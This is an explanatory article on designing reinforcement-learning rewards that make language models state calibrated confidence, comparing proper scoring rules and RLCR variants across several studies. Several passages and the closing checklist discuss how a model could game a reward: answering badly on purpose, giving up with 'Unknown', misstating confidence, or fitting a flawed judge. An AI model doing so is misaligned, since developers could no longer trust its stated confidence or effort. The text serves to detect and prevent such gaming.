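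Some models receive a list of options, such as the departments that might handle a letter, and return a probability for each instead of writing an answer and a percentage. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for such models that comes from an open-source project. The training program draws one option at random according to the model's probabilities and gives a reward equal to that option's correctness minus its probability.

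Let $q_a$ be the probability of option *a*, and let $z_a$ be 1 if that option is right and 0 otherwise. The basic form of reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters in proportion to the reward times $\nabla \ln q_a$, the direction that makes the drawn option more likely. Since $q_a\nabla\ln q_a=\nabla q_a$, the average change is

$$\sum_a q_a(z_a-q_a)\nabla\ln q_a=\sum_a(z_a-q_a)\nabla q_a=-\tfrac12\nabla\sum_a(q_a-z_a)^2.$$

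This is half the change that would come from reducing the Brier loss directly, summed over the options.

Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, when their true chances of being correct are 70% and 30%. Sampling A then earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, and sampling B earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so training moves probability from A to B. When the model's probabilities reach 70% and 30%, both averages are zero and training stops shifting them. With a reward for correctness alone, training would not settle at those probabilities.

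It is better to choose between versions of a model by their Brier score on held-out questions than by their average reward, which doesn't measure progress. An honest model averages exactly zero, while one that gives A 60% averages 0.02, so a developer who keeps the version with the highest average reward will pick an underconfident one.

This reward is useful when developers can learn only the result of the chosen option. For example, sending a letter to one department shows whether that department was right, but if it was wrong, doesn't show which one was right. When developers know the right option in advance, Antunes and colleagues recommend training directly on a proper score. This has the same best policy and avoids the noise of random draws.

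### Does it matter which proper score you train with?

When a model only states the probability of an event, it can't deliberately choose a wrong answer or make the event fail to happen, so a proper scoring rule is a safe reward on its own. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares five such rules in this setting.

They trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, giving the model only articles published before a cutoff date. They then tested it on 965 other questions, five times each. They used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Two of the scores come from the beta family, which lets the designer choose which probabilities matter most. One emphasised low probabilities and the other those near 50%.

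| Training reward | Brier score | Logarithmic loss | Calibration error (ECE) | Chance of ranking a "yes" event above a "no" event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
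| Beta, near 50% | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

All five rewards improved the forecasts. Brier training gave the best Brier score, by only 0.0005, and logarithmic training gave the lowest calibration error. When the researchers repeated these two conditions with three random seeds each, logarithmic training did better on both measures. Its Brier score averaged 0.1651, compared with 0.1662 for Brier training, and its calibration error averaged 0.043, compared with 0.066. Brier training's 0.0005 lead in the main comparison was therefore too small to be meaningful.

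A statistical model of the errors showed a more consistent difference. Training with the Brier score made the forecasts more informative about which events would happen, while training with the logarithmic score left less random noise in them. If that holds for other models, the Brier score would suit forecasts that people average over several runs, and the logarithmic score single forecasts that people act on directly.

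The reward that concentrated on probabilities near 50% was the weakest. Only 28.5% of the events in the test happened, so many good forecasts were far below 50%, where this reward hardly distinguishes between them. A developer should avoid a score that is insensitive to differences in the range where most good forecasts will fall.

### Training a model to give several answers

A user who reads "A, 70%" doesn't learn which answers make up the other 30%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, by a group that included most of the RLCR researchers, extends the reward to several answers. The model lists *K* different answers with a confidence for each, and earns one point per right answer minus the average Brier loss of the *K* confidences. With three answers, an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right adds about 0.07 to the expected reward, while a deliberately wrong one adds nothing, so the model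 benefits from listing unlikely but possible alternatives.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way to give three answers at once (*K* = 3) and compared it with a model trained on ordinary RLCR and run three times. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, the three answers included an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, against 0.65 for the separate runs, and used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But the first answer was right only 43% of the time, against 55% for ordinary RLCR. On programming tasks, the method produced more correct solutions (1.38 against 0.89), and its first answer was also right more often.

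On the medical cases, the first answer had a calibration error of only 0.01. On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the error was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. The model tended to give three confidences that added up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. A lower total would have earned a higher reward in such cases, but training didn't correct this tendency.

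Ordinary RLCR is often better for a user who needs one answer, while a doctor who wants to know which illnesses to rule out may prefer a list of possible answers with confidences. An evaluator should compare the sum of those confidences with how often the list contains the right answer.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, changed RLCR to reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar questions. Their model states one confidence in its answer, $q$, and another in its reasoning, $r$. The reward is the RLCR reward minus an extra penalty:

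$$\lambda_1(q-r)^2 \ \text{ if the answer is right}, \qquad \lambda_2\,r^2 \ \text{ if it is wrong}.$$

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on six mathematics sets and six sets from other subjects.

| Reward | Mathematics: accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | Other subjects: accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
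| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost and further lowered the calibration error, which fell from 0.22 to 0.17 on other subjects with Qwen3-8B. But on those subjects the smaller model was only 54% likely to give a right answer more confidence than a wrong one, the same as with RLCR. Its confidence was therefore lower on average but not much more informative.

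The new reward isn't proper. If both weights are 0.5 and the answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting about 63% confidence in the answer and 44% in the reasoning. It still can't gain by making deliberate errors, because the best expected reward rises with the chance of being right. But a model that followed the reward perfectly would be underconfident. The extra terms may help because models trained with RLCR remain overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, and lowering their confidence partly corrects this.

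Lee and Lee also tested each term separately. Outside mathematics, the penalty for wrong answers accounted for the improvement in calibration, and on its own it gave a calibration error of 0.15. In theory, honest answer confidence is still optimal under that penalty alone, since the model can avoid the penalty by stating 0% confidence in its reasoning. The penalty may affect answer confidence because models tend to state similar numbers for their answers and their reasoning, so lowering one also lowers the other. A developer who uses RL-ARC should check for underconfidence on familiar questions.

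### How far trained confidence carries over

A model's confidence can be well calibrated on its training data but much less so on other data. The RLCR model's calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on the six other datasets. Simpler corrections have the same problem. Antunes and colleagues adjusted their model's probabilities to fit one kind of data, but this made its forecasts worse on another kind.

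One reason may be that models can predict their accuracy from different clues. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) examines which signals trained confidence follows, and how this depends on the similarity between test and training questions. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 on test questions afterward, and it improved for every model and dataset. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first used the confidence models stated in words, while the second used a simple formula applied to their internal state.

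A high correlation between confidence and correctness doesn't show what the model's confidence is based on. If it reflects how consistently the model would give the same answer, the model will be overconfident wherever every run repeats the same mistake. If the model has learned that questions on a certain subject are usually easy, it will be overconfident on the hard ones. An evaluator can test for both problems by including questions that the model gets wrong in the same way on every run, and by comparing its confidence on easy and hard questions within a subject.

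A model's stated confidence may depend little on the reasoning it writes. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Their stated confidence changed little when parts of the reasoning were replaced or removed, or when the reasoning contained the model's own doubts. Calibration training sometimes made this worse. Methods that did well on the usual calibration measures scored near zero or below on a measure of whether confidence depended on the reasoning. Such a model can be calibrated on average and still fail to lower its confidence when its reasoning identifies an error.

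Habits from before training also limit what a reward can teach. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of reinforcement learning relies on confidence values the model already produces. If a model states 60% in only one reply out of a hundred, a group of eight replies has about an 8% chance of containing it, so training seldom rewards it. The three confidences that kept adding up to 100% may be an example of this. Preparing the model with examples that use the whole range of confidences could help, but accuracy fell after such preparation in the RLCR experiments, which is a reason to keep it light.

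### Tasks without a checkable answer

To use any of these rewards, developers need to know whether an answer was right. For forecasts, they can wait for the outcome or train on past events, as Turtel and colleagues did. Long answers are harder to judge, but they often contain claims that someone can check. Tan and colleagues cite a method that attaches a confidence to each sentence and scores that confidence against a judgement of whether the sentence is true.

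A trained judge can sometimes replace the answer key. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a model to give probabilities for listed options, using the logarithmic and Brier scores. For questions whose text lacked the necessary evidence, the target was an equal probability for every option. They then trained another model with this judge as the only reward, without an answer key, and that model's accuracy rose from 37% to 52%. This gain in correctness doesn't show that training on a judge's verdicts can make a model's confidence honest.

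If the judge is imperfect, RLCR trains a model to predict the judge's verdict rather than the truth. Suppose the judge misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is certain of its answer maximizes its expected reward by stating 90% confidence, and one with a 70% chance of being right does so by stating 66%. A developer who knows these error rates can convert the stated numbers back into the chance that the answer is right. They can't do this if the judge's mistakes depend on an answer's content or wording, for example because the judge prefers confident language. In that case, the developer should check the model's confidence against a sample of answers marked by experts.

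Tan and colleagues leave open how a model should answer questions that lack necessary information. It could reply "there isn't enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess with a confidence near 0%. Under RLCR, which reply earns more depends on how the grader marks the first one. If the grader marks it wrong, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns slightly more. If the text clearly doesn't settle the question, the grader should mark "not enough information" as correct.

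A poem or a piece of advice may have no correct answer for a model to be confident about. In those cases, a developer can reward quality by other means and leave stated confidence out of the reward.

### A checklist for choosing a reward

1. Decide whether the model chooses what it will be marked on. If it only states the probability of a given event, use a proper score alone. If it chooses an answer, add a reward for correctness.

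2. Calculate the expected reward of an honest model at chances of 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. If it falls anywhere, the model can gain by answering badly on purpose.

3. At each of these chances, find the confidence that earns the most. Include every other term in the reward, such as deductions for length, because a proper score stops being proper when another term depends on the stated confidence.

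4. Start with correctness minus the Brier loss. Change the weights on the thresholds only if the product has a clear reason to penalise false confidence more than needless doubt, or the reverse.

5. Check that the training algorithm keeps the rewards on their original scale. With GRPO, switch off the division by the standard deviation.

6. Before training, collect the confidences that the model states on a few hundred questions. If nearly all of them are above 90%, the model may need examples of lower ones first.

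7. During training, track accuracy separately for easy and hard questions, and count replies such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A fall on hard questions alone is an early sign that the model is giving up on purpose.

8. Compare rewards over several training runs, using a proper score on held-out questions. Include subjects that the training left out, and compare each result with a model that always states its average accuracy.
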